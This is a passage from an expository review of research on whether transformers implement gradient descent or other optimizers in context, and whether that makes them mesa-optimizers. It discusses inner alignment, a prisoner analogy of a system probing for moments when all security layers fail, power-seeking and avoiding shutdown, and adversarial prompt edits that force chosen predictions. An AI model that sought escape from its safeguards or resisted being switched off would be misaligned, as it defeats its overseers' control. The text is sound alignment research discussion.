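They therefore trained linear probes to recover two quantities from each layer's activations. The first was the next state, $s_{t+1}$, which the network's intermediate results should approach layer by layer if it takes gradient steps. The second was the corrected current state, $(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$, which the activations should approach if the network is preconditioning its input. Both probes became more accurate with depth and context length. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a hybrid algorithm that reduces the mesa-objective and also makes it easier to minimize. The six-layer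 network came close to the exact least-squares solver but did not match it.

Finding the corrected state is stronger evidence than the improvement in the first probe, because a network that solved the task in another way would have no obvious reason to compute the corrected state. Any network that predicts well must contain good information about the next state by its last layer, so some improvement in the first probe is expected. In a further test, the researchers gave the corrected states recovered by the probes to a linear model that took a single gradient step, and it predicted significantly better than with the raw states. The activations therefore contain a version of the corrected state that is good enough to be useful, but a probe cannot show that the network's later layers use it.

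### Standard transformers and harder sequences

The next experiments removed most of the simplifications. The transformers used softmax attention and received raw states with positional information, so they now had to bind tokens themselves.

To check whether they did, the researchers measured how strongly the first layer's output at each position changed when they varied each earlier input. The output depended mostly on the current state and the one before it, and attention maps showed the same pattern. The same was true of hybrid networks with one softmax layer followed by layers of another type. This is fairly direct evidence for binding, since it shows where the information in each token comes from.

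The computation after the first layer is harder to establish. The weights of these networks still had some recognizable structure, but not enough for the researchers to read off a clean algorithm, so they used probes again. They suspected that the input layer, which turns the raw states into the network's internal vectors, left too many ways of representing the same data. In a seven-layer softmax network, the corrected state became steadily easier to recover through the early layers, while the probe for the next state improved sharply at the last layer. This is the expected pattern if the network uses most of its layers for preconditioning and then takes one gradient step. Results were similar for networks with the other usual transformer components, including MLPs (small nonlinear networks that process each position separately between attention layers).

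The evidence that softmax networks use this particular algorithm after token binding therefore comes from probes. The researchers found a direct match between weights only for the linear networks.

The revised version of October 2024 covers a wider range of sequences, including some in which the network receives only part of the underlying state. Suppose a point moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees, and the network receives only its horizontal position: 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2 and so on. Predicting the next number takes the last two observations, because 1 is followed first by −1 and later by 2, but each new number always equals the latest one minus the one before it. Token binding therefore has to gather several past observations into each token to make the sequence a regression problem again.

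The revision includes a proof that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the maximum-likelihood prediction of the next observation given the last $k$ observations is a linear function of them. Least squares on tokens that combine several observations is therefore a suitable method even when the full state is hidden, but only experiments can show whether training finds it.

The researchers also extended the work to nonlinear systems, where no matrix takes one state directly to the next. A transformer can use its MLPs to transform the states, then fit a linear model to the result. The 2022 paper had used this approach for sine waves. The mesa-parameters are still those of a linear model, but the model now works on features learned in training.

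The learned algorithm depends on the training data, even for linear systems. In a footnote to the first version, the researchers reported that training on sequences that shrink towards a fixed point led to different algorithms. Next-token prediction can therefore produce the proposed algorithm, but not for every linear rule, let alone every kind of sequence. The researchers doubted that building and solving least-squares problems would explain trained transformers in general. They also tested language models on English text, but judged the results insufficient to say whether standard transformers use mesa-optimization.

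### How the description changed

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* claimed in its conference abstract that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that they learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass. The first version of the 2023 paper defined mesa-optimization as a learned process in the forward pass that constructs an internal objective and then finds a solution through optimization. This definition allows methods other than gradient descent, but it requires the network to set up the problem as well as solve it. In the experiments, token binding corresponds to this setup step.

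The first abstract also made a much larger claim, proposing that transformers perform so well because of an "architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". The abstract for a 2024 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, kept the phrase. The experiments give this claim little support, because they show only that some transformers acquire such an algorithm on some synthetic sequences. Showing that the architecture favors such an algorithm, and that this explains the success of transformers, would require comparisons with other architectures and far more evidence from ordinary text.

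By October 2024 the abstract had changed completely. It no longer contained the word "mesa-optimization" and instead described a "subsidiary learning algorithm" that adjusts the model as new inputs arrive. The emphasis had moved from the architecture to the training process, and the researchers now explained in-context learning as a product of minimizing next-token prediction error. This explanation fits their experiments better, because they had trained the networks on that task and then examined them. It is still a broad claim for evidence that comes mainly from small networks and artificial sequences.

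The revision kept the title and still used "mesa-optimizers" in the body of the paper. In the first version, the researchers credited the word to Hubinger and colleagues and explained it as the discovery or selection of an optimization algorithm through learning. They declined to comment on the possible risks of mesa-optimization but suggested that their networks might interest AI safety researchers as a toy model of it. The revision gave a narrower reason for using the word, which was to stress that the transformer acquires the mechanism through training.

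## Do trained transformers really run gradient descent in context?

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can mean that suitable weights would make a transformer run gradient descent, that training on regression problems finds such weights, or that language models trained on ordinary text work this way. Researchers have proved that suitable weights exist. Training finds them in the simplest networks, but deeper networks seem to learn a faster method than plain gradient descent, and the evidence that language models run gradient descent is weak.

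### What transformers can compute

Proposition 1 showed that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step, and similar proofs now exist for many other algorithms. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Second-order methods use both the slope and the curvature of the loss, so they need far fewer steps than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that approximates the least-squares formula directly, which is difficult because the formula involves division and linear attention only multiplies and adds. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a related construction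 for masked attention, and cites earlier proofs for ridge regression and for choosing the strength of the ridge penalty by testing it on held-out examples.

The same architecture can run many algorithms, so these proofs don't establish which one a trained transformer uses. They don't even establish that it uses an optimization algorithm, because it could compute the answer from a formula instead of searching for it.

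### What a single layer learns

In the 2022 experiments, a trained linear attention layer behaved just like one gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explained why. They proved that the lowest possible training loss for such a layer, on random linear regression problems, belongs to weights that carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Here, preconditioning means that the step size differs between directions of the input. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and each prompt has $n$ examples, the best step size in that direction is

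$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

When all the variances are equal, so are the step sizes, and the layer performs plain gradient descent. If the inputs instead have two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the best step sizes with a very large number of examples are close to 1/100 and 1, which cancels out the difference in curvature. With only 10 examples, they are about 1/120 and 1/11. The step size shrinks much more in the second direction because a small sample gives an unreliable estimate of the curvature.

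These step sizes are part of the trained weights, so they suit the average prompt and can't adjust to an unusual one. The layer still follows the gradient of the squared error on the prompt, which supports describing it as a step of an optimization algorithm, although the step sizes are chosen during training rather than computed from the prompt.

Ahn and colleagues' theorem identifies the best weights but doesn't prove that training reaches them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proved that it does for a single layer. For deeper linear transformers, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain critical points (weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero) correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, one per layer. Training could stop at one of those points or somewhere else. In experiments with three layers, they did find the predicted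 structure. One of the critical points corresponds to GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had found in trained networks.

### When next-token prediction leads to a gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked the same question about networks that predict the next element of a sequence. Their "mesa-optimization hypothesis" is that a trained transformer's forward pass amounts to optimizing an inner objective on the data in its context. Their network is a single linear attention layer that receives ready-made pairs of neighboring states, as in the simplest experiments of 2023. The sequences are simpler than in those experiments because the hidden matrix $W$ is diagonal, so it only multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own number of magnitude 1.

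Whether training leads to gradient descent depends on how the first state of each sequence is chosen. The proof requires a product of up to four different coordinates of that state to average to zero whenever at least one of them appears only to the first power. Certain higher moments must also be finite. Independent coordinates with an average of zero meet this condition, including those drawn from a normal distribution. The gradient is then zero throughout training for the weights that would make the layer mix coordinates, so those weights stay at zero if they start there.

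Zheng and colleagues proved that training then converges to one gradient step on the least-squares loss, starting from $W = 0$. After $t$ states, the learning rate is $c/(t-1)$, and for long training sequences

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}$$

where $x$ is a coordinate of the first state. The proof covers the course of training as well as its best possible result, although it assumes diagonal starting weights and infinitely small training steps.

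The resulting algorithm can still predict badly. For a standard normal distribution, the two averages are 3 and 15, so $c$ is 1/5. If the states are single numbers and the correct $W$ is −1, a sequence that starts at 1 continues −1, 1, −1 and so on. Each pair then contributes −1 to the gradient step, and the layer estimates $W$ as −0.2. If the sequence starts at 2, each pair contributes −4 and the estimate is −0.8. A start of 3 gives −1.8. Dividing by the number of pairs lets a fixed learning rate work for sequences of any length, but the rate still suits only one magnitude of starting value. Averaged over all starting values, the estimate is a fifth of the correct value. A higher rate would help with small starting values, but training keeps the rate low because the largest ones would otherwise produce enormous squared errors.

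To recover the rule that generated the sequence, the layer needs a stronger condition on the data. With $c = \kappa_1/\kappa_2$, where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the two averages in the formula above, long sequences must satisfy

$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} \cdot \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_i x_i^* \, x_t \;\to\; x_t$$

where $x_i^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $x_i$. In other words, the single gradient step must leave the current state undistorted before $W$ acts on it. For single numbers, this means that every sequence must start at the same magnitude. Zheng and colleagues' own example is a first state with one nonzero coordinate, which is always either $c_0$ or $-c_0$ for some fixed number $c_0$. They proved that the stronger condition is both necessary and sufficient when the first one holds, and noted that common distributions such as the normal and the Poisson fail it.

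They also examined a case that violates the first condition, in which every sequence starts with a state of all ones. When they prevented the weights from mixing coordinates during training, the layer again learned to perform one gradient step. They proved that without this restriction, training does not end at plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. In their simulations the layer learned something closer to preconditioned gradient descent, but they did not prove what it converges to.

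The hypothesis holds for one layer on some data but fails, at least for plain gradient descent, on other data that look just as simple. Even when it holds, "mesa-optimizer" describes only how the layer computes its prediction. The layer takes one step to reduce the loss and may end up far from the minimum.

### Deeper networks and Newton's method

A standard transformer has more layers, and they seem to make progress much faster than gradient descent would. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer network on Garg and colleagues' regression task, with inputs of 20 numbers and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer for each of its layers, so that they could see what it would have predicted at that depth. They compared these predictions with successive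 iterations of gradient descent and of Iterative Newton, a second-order method that gradually improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5 and $X^\top y$ is 10. If the query is 4, the correct answer is 8. With a learning rate of 0.1 for gradient descent and a starting estimate of $M = 0.1$ for Newton, the two methods predict:

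| Iteration | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.97 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 7.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the initial error that remains. Gradient descent would need 16 steps to match the fifth iteration of Newton's method.

From the third layer to about the ninth, each layer of the trained network advanced its predictions by roughly three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. In a harder version of the task, half the directions had variance 100 and the other half had variance 1, with a new random orientation in every prompt. The network performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. Fixed step sizes of the kind Ahn and colleagues described would not help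 here, because the steep directions change from prompt to prompt, so the network must get its information about curvature from the examples.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but it doesn't identify Newton's method as the algorithm. Fu and colleagues found a similar match with another second-order method, BFGS, and claim only that the network approximates some method of this type. They also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations, but a 12-layer network built that way could run only four, so the trained network must be doing something else to match the results of 21.

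Fu and colleagues' position is also fairly close to von Oswald and colleagues'. GD++ already goes beyond plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues showing that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton and converge as fast. Whether to call that variant gradient descent or a second-order method is mostly a question of naming. Both kinds of method reduce the squared error on the prompt step by step, so Fu and colleagues' result casts much more doubt on the claim that transformers run gradient descent than on the claim that they run an optimizer.

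### Testing the algorithms with false examples

These comparisons all use ordinary prompts, on which every good method gives nearly the same answer. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts on which the methods disagree. They altered examples in a prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction, then checked whether the same alteration had the same effect on a different learner.

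For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 predicts 6, as does least squares. If an attacker replaces the first pair with (6, 2), the gradient step predicts $0.2 \times (2 \times 6 + 4 \times 2) \times 3 = 12$. Least squares divides by the sum of the squared inputs, which is now 40, so it predicts only $(20/40) \times 3 = 1.5$. An attack designed to make the gradient step predict 12 would therefore fail against least squares.

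Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can make a single linear attention layer give any prediction by replacing one example. Their formula for this attack worked almost perfectly on trained linear layers. On networks with GPT-2's architecture, it made the predictions worse but did not produce the attacker's chosen value, so these networks do not run one step of gradient descent. This conclusion is fairly weak, since the 2022 paper had already found that deeper networks do better than a single step.

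The comparison with least squares is more damaging to earlier claims. When the researchers altered prompts to fool the transformers, least squares often made quite different predictions from the transformers, and the gap grew as the target moved further from the correct answer. Alterations designed to fool least squares had similar effects on some of the transformers but not others. Garg and colleagues' network had also departed from least squares when they tripled its inputs. Matching least squares on typical prompts therefore doesn't prove that a network runs a general algorithm for it.

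Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, attacks transferred well between those with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones, although their accuracy without attacks was similar. This suggests that the same training procedure can produce different algorithms. Anwar and colleagues caution that they studied behavior rather than mechanisms, and that the networks might contain different versions of the same algorithm.

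They also found that training a network on prompts with three altered examples made it considerably more robust to prompts with seven. Neither least squares nor a single gradient step is robust to such outliers, so a network that resists them must have learned a different method. It might still be minimizing a loss, but not simply the squared error over all the examples.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models (2025)* similarly notes that a network may be able to express a precise algorithm without being able to learn it from data. It adds that results from simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that can fit nonlinear functions.

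### Tests on language models

Language models raise a further difficulty, because their training data are not a series of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that earlier work had mostly shown that transformers can simulate gradient descent, or learn to when researchers train them on such problems. Neither result establishes that models trained on natural text run gradient descent in context.

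They first compared the construction in Proposition 1 with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In a model of that size, over 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a network can represent the same information in rotated coordinates, which would fill in the zeros without changing the calculation.

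Shen and colleagues also argue that language models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch is not, because it averages the gradients of all the examples. They gave LLaMA eight demonstrations from AGNews, a dataset of news topics, in 10 different orders, and its output probabilities varied more than those of fine-tuned models. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, replied that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done. But Shen and colleagues had tested two such methods, SGD and Adam, and LLaMA was still much more sensitive to order.

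Sensitivity to the order of demonstrations rules out exact gradient descent on the whole batch, but not every gradient-like algorithm. A language model's causal mask prevents it from using later demonstrations when it processes earlier ones, so its output could depend on their order even if it took gradient steps on its context.

Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on four classification datasets, using one to eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value weights of one layer, where Proposition 1 places the small model, for 200 passes through the data. They compared accuracy, the 10 most likely next tokens, and those tokens' probabilities. Fine-tuning gave clearly different results from in-context learning on all three measures. With eight demonstrations, fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy, depending on the dataset.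 It took 512 demonstrations to reach 65% to 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer.

The comparison of likely tokens is less informative than the difference in accuracy, because most pairs of fine-tuned models also had little overlap with each other, even though gradient descent produced both. The researchers also couldn't test every part of the network that might contain a small model. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, and conceded that a claim covering every model and task may be too strong.

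Deutch and colleagues re-examined Dai and colleagues' evidence using the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. Dai and colleagues had compared how in-context learning and fine-tuning change the attention outputs, but they scaled the output vectors to the same length before calculating the changes. Deutch and colleagues showed that this scaling can leave part of the original vector in both changes, which makes them look alike. Even two unrelated random changes can have a similarity of 0.25 if they are large enough. Without the scaling, the average similarity in Deutch and colleagues' tests fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

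They also tested models with random weights. An untrained model cannot have learned an optimization algorithm, so its similarity scores show how much similarity to expect without one.

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
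| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For the attention outputs, the untrained model did at least as well on four of the five datasets. For changes in the attention scores, however, the trained model had a large advantage on SST5 and smaller ones on SST2 and Subj. These results remove most of the support that Dai and colleagues' similarity scores had seemed to provide for the hypothesis, but they don't prove it false.

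Another reason to doubt that trained transformers run gradient descent in context is that each layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers, in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. Similarity in the attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167 on average, but it fell on AGNews and remained low overall. They could not rule out that the improvement came from something incidental, such as larger updates.

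They point out that "gradient descent" means different things in the papers on each side. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights, which involves calculations through the whole network. Von Oswald and colleagues meant gradient descent on a much smaller model, usually a linear one, which the network represents in its activations. Evidence against the first kind is therefore not evidence against the second. If language models contain an optimizer, it is more plausibly the smaller kind, but fine-tuning experiments are a poor way to look for it.

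*From Words to Numbers* (2024), which studied regression with existing language models, still called the question "a topic of debate". *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists imitating gradient descent among the theoretical explanations of in-context learning, citing mainly the regression results.

### The Bayesian account

Another explanation is that the model infers which task it faces. Shen and colleagues trace this idea to Xie and colleagues, who described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible task, and gives more weight to the tasks that fit the data. On this account, the model gets its prior from training on text. The lines "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain" make translation into French much more probable than other tasks, so the model continues by translating into French.

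For linear regression, Bayesian inference and optimization can give identical answers. For example, a learner might see the (x, y) pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and assume that the weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise has variance 5. Its best estimate of the weight is then $10/(5+5) = 1$. Ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives the same estimate by minimizing a loss. Akyürek and colleagues found that their network's predictions followed ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, which is evidence for both descriptions.

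A different prior can make their estimates differ. If the prior allows only weights of 1 and 2.5, and the noise variance is known to be 1, the learner's average estimate from the same pairs is about 2.3. Least squares doesn't use the prior, so it still gives 2. Garg and colleagues' results rule out a prior limited to the functions their network had trained on, but are compatible with a broader one.

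Order sensitivity is also a problem for this account. If the demonstrations are independent examples of one task, exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer in any order. Language models' answers depend on the order, so the models can at best approximate Bayesian inference.

The Bayesian account describes which answer the model should reach, but not how the network computes it. A network might reach the Bayesian answer by minimizing a penalized loss in its forward pass, and then both accounts would be true. They conflict when the network only recognizes a task it has already learned. It then doesn't need to build a loss from the examples or fit new parameters, and its improvement with more examples would only resemble an optimizer's progress. Shen and colleagues suspected that recognition explains why LLaMA needed so few demonstrations in its prompt compared with fine-tuning. They also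 pointed out that adding "Think step by step" to a prompt can improve a model's answers even when there are no demonstrations for gradient descent to use.

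## Is an in-context learner an optimizer by the 2019 definition?

Some small transformers clearly improve an internal estimate as they process the examples in a prompt, whether by gradient steps or by a faster method. But the 2019 definition also requires the system to search through possible solutions and represent its objective explicitly. Alignment researchers had argued about both requirements for years before anyone applied the term "mesa-optimization" to transformers that do regression, and most of the later objections go back to those arguments.

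### Two claims in one word

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the definition excludes some of the systems that most worried alignment researchers. Humans are the standard example of mesa-optimizers because of the analogy with evolution, yet people seldom search explicitly. The post argues that someone making a decision usually considers at most three or four options, and that the brain probably doesn't score even those against an explicit objective.

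The definition also misses some failures of inner alignment. In a toy game called Chests and Keys, going to the nearest key is a good stand-in for earning the reward. A small network can learn this as a simple rule: move towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise follow the wall. It may keep going after keys when they are no longer worth having, even though it does no internal search. The author therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", for a system doing something so bad after deployment that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

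Several commenters thought this went too far, since people do sometimes plan explicitly, for example to get out of debt. One of them compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape, Carol never thinks about it, and Bob works on it for one hour a day. For the other 23 hours, Bob behaves like Carol. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol 99.999% of the time, but Bob will look for a moment when all five fail together. So a search can matter even if it explains only a small part of what a system does. This would also be true of a language model in which a few attention heads ran an optimizer while the rest of the network processed grammar and facts.

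A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to the post that the term combines two claims, "Optimisers" and "Mesa≠Base". The first is that optimization is a good description of how trained agents work. The second is that the goals of such agents generally differ from the reward used in training. The co-author was happy to drop the first claim and regretted that the term tied the two together. Vlad Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, later recommended reading a simpler post of his alongside the paper, partly because the post puts less emphasis on the mechanism of optimization.

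The papers on in-context learning did the opposite, keeping the claim about optimizers and leaving out the one about goals. If "Mesa≠Base" is the central part of the concept, then even a perfect demonstration that a forward pass performs gradient descent addresses the less important part.

### Search, control and formulas

The word "search" also caused problems. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* responded to the 2019 paper by dividing optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process has only one course of events, and everything it does along the way counts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try several routes and then choose the best. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control.

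Some controllers contain a selection process. A chess program has to play each game well, one move at a time, but it chooses each move by examining and evaluating many possible ones, so it passes the test for search. A missile that calculates its course from a formula instead of comparing courses fails the test, even though it may have a simple model of its target's path, and so it has no goal in the 2019 paper's sense.

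Demski classes gradient descent as selection, although it usually gets imperfect feedback. A network that ran many gradient steps on the context would also count as selection. A network that runs only one step is harder to classify. Demski points out that a process that cannot evaluate any options has to produce a single one and try to make it good, which is pure control. A single attention layer works much like this. It starts from a fixed initial weight, makes one adjustment whose direction depends on the examples, and never compares the result with anything.

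A network that computes least squares from the formula would be closer to the missile. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives $10/5 = 2$ directly, without any search, while gradient descent with a small learning rate approaches 2 over many steps. On a strict reading of the definition, the network that runs gradient descent is an optimizer and the one that uses the formula is not, although their predictions end up the same. But whether a network uses a formula or a series of steps is much less relevant to the danger Hubinger and colleagues had in mind than whether a system seeks doors or red things.

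### Learning from rewards with fixed weights

A 2020 debate concerned networks that learn from rewards while their weights stay fixed, such as the one Wang and colleagues had trained to choose between two options. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms* presented this research to the Alignment Forum, where some readers took it as a sign that mesa-optimization was already common. The post had more votes than any earlier one on the forum when a commenter objected that the result followed clearly from basic theory. An agent that faces unknown options has to use the rewards so far to choose well, much as a network that plays Pong has to use the ball's position. By itself, this kind of learning is almost no evidence that the weights encode a search.

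A defender of the post pointed to an experiment that tested whether a trained network was model-free or model-based. A model-free system favors actions that have been rewarded before, while a model-based one plans by using an internal model of its environment to predict the results of each action. The researchers concluded that their network was model-based. Planning of this kind is a form of search, so the finding would be stronger evidence of optimization than success at choosing between two options, provided that no simpler set of rules could produce the same choices.

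Hubinger thought that some tasks require learning within the network, because training can change the weights only after the network has acted, and acting well may depend on learning something first. Another participant doubted that anything within a single forward pass could count as "learning", since the word suggests a lasting change. Hubinger gave language modeling as an example, where a network has to infer from the prompt what the writer is trying to do before it can predict what comes next. The other participant accepted the example, but added that learning in this everyday sense need not involve an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

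Demski used a series of weather-forecasting examples to show how gradual the difference between applying a fixed rule and learning can be. If rainy days always come in pairs, a model that knows this will forecast rain after the first rainy day, and nobody would say that it had learned anything from that day. Now suppose that rain becomes more likely with every rainy day in a row. The model's forecasts of rain improve as the wet spell goes on, which looks like learning from examples, though the model is still just applying a fixed rule. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the model has to infer which one currently holds, and it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. Demski saw no sharp boundary between these cases, but thought that at some point a general method becomes easier to acquire than all the special cases, and that the result might then count as mesa-optimization.

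Transformers trained on regression learn methods that generalize to a limited extent. Garg and colleagues' network learned one that works for new functions, but only within a narrow family that the researchers chose.

### Objectives that are only implicit

Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* keeps the idea of a learned objective but does not require it to be explicit. It considers networks that are trained with rewards on many tasks and then given new tasks with observations but no rewards. To do well on these, a network must have learned its own version of the reward function, which it can use to evaluate its performance. Leike calls this version implicit because developers may be unable to find or inspect it.

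In his toy example, each option returns a list of numbers, and the hidden reward is a fixed function $f$ of that list. Suppose one option returns (3, 1) and another (1, 4). If $f$ picks the first number, the first option is better, with a reward of 3 against 1. If $f$ picks the second number, the second option is better, with a reward of 4 against 1. A network could explore and compare options in the same way in both cases. Only its version of $f$ would differ, so it makes sense to call $f$ its objective, even if nobody can locate $f$ in the weights.

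The regression networks did not have to infer an objective, because good performance meant a small squared error in every prompt. Training could build the consequences of that loss into the weights without a separate component that represents the loss.

### The argument over the 2022 paper

These issues came up again in December 2022, when a LessWrong post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, summarized the new paper by von Oswald and colleagues. A commenter called davidad complained that readers could easily miss the main point, "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The post's author added the remark to the summary but was more interested in the mechanism. In the author's view, earlier systems that learn from rewards in context had also shown mesa-optimization, and the new result was that some of it seemed to work by something like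 gradient descent.

One reader accepted that the networks contained an optimization process but thought it had little to do with the usual worries about power-seeking. Those worries center on the argument that very different goals can all give a system reasons to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. The argument applies to objectives that depend on the real-world consequences of a system's outputs, and a loss that measures how well a line fits some points doesn't depend on them.

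Another participant replied that this was no part of the definition. The paper describes a learned process that uses gradient descent to reduce a squared error, so davidad had used the word correctly. If only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, then ordinary training by gradient descent would not count either, which seems absurd. The first reader answered that the definition was the problem, because it "doesn't catch much of the danger or exciting stuff". As an example of a harmless objective, the reader gave

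$$L(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$$

A program that minimizes this function finds the square root of 2 or its negative. The reader argued that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize.

The definition doesn't require an optimizer to be dangerous, as the distinction between optimizers and their goals implies. But the objection is right that a network can meet the definition without giving anyone a reason to worry, and davidad's headline could suggest otherwise to readers who associate the word with its original purpose.

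Some skeptics of the case for concern had argued that training would probably not favor internal optimization algorithms, because they are not an efficient or natural structure for a network to learn. Another commenter argued that the paper refutes this claim but does not address the separate argument that training would favor optimizers that merely try to predict well over ones that pursue results in the world. This division seems fair, although experiments with small networks on a task that is itself an optimization problem are not enough to refute the first argument. They show that training can produce such a structure, but give little evidence of how often it does so in other settings.

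Von Oswald joined the discussion and agreed that the paper had explained the mechanism only in transformers made entirely of attention layers, and only for the simple problems it studied.

### Can the objective be swapped?

A commenter called nostalgebraist raised the more fundamental objection that the networks did not meet the definition. The definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, and nostalgebraist could find no such representation in the networks.

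The objection rests on a distinction between programs that take any function as input and compute its derivative, and programs that compute a particular function $g$, which happens to be the derivative of another function. The attention layers in the paper are of the second kind. They can't take the gradient of an arbitrary loss, and nobody could redirect them towards a different one. Unless an optimizer has to be of the first kind, nostalgebraist argued, any program would count as one, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

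The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show how much the choice of loss matters. With an initial weight of 0, the errors are −2 and −4. A gradient step on half the average squared error multiplies each error by its input and moves the weight by

$$\eta \cdot \frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2}{2} = 5\eta$$

The average absolute error ignores the size of each error and uses only its sign, so the same step moves the weight by

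$$\eta \cdot \frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 2}{2} = 1.5\eta$$

The attention layer computes the first result. Multiplying its learning rate by 0.3 would produce the second result, but only for this prompt. If the second pair were (2, 20), the squared-error step would grow to 21 times the learning rate, while the absolute-error step would stay at 1.5 times. Because the two losses respond differently to an outlier, no single learning rate can make their steps match on every prompt.

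Choosing other weights for the layer doesn't help either. The token (2, 4) is twice the token (1, 2), so in a linear layer its value and key are also twice as large, whatever the weights. The second pair therefore always contributes four times as much as the first. This is correct for the squared error, where the contributions are 2 and 8, but wrong for the absolute error, where they are 1 and 2.

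Some changes of objective are possible within the layer. Flipping the sign of its values moves the weight by −5 times the learning rate. The altered layer can be described equally well as fitting the targets −2 and −4 or as increasing the distance to the original targets, 2 and 4. For a first step from 0, both descriptions refer to the same calculation, because the layer has no separate parts for the objective and the method of optimizing it. This supports nostalgebraist's view that the objective is not explicit.

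The post's author found the idea of an optimizer as a retargetable search process convincing and added a link to the comment, but wondered what would count as retargeting. Would it be enough if an instruction in the prompt determined whether a transformer circuit ran gradient descent on the squared error, the absolute error or the largest single error? What if the prompt had no such effect, but changing one parameter inside the network switched the loss? At what point has someone built a new circuit instead of retargeting the old one?

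For the two versions of the example, such a circuit would have to produce these steps from a weight of 0:

| Loss | Step for (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Step for (1, 2) and (2, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average squared error | $5\eta$ | $21\eta$ |
| Average absolute error | $1.5\eta$ | $1.5\eta$ |
| Largest absolute error | $2\eta$ | $2\eta$ |

Nothing rules this out for a transformer with nonlinear layers, which can compute signs and pick out the largest error. But a circuit with three built-in rules and a switch still could not handle a fourth loss. Nostalgebraist had made part of this point earlier, writing that layers for the absolute error would probably be possible but would again have their one function built in. The post's author suspected that there may be no clear cutoff, as there is none for "agent" and other terms in the field.

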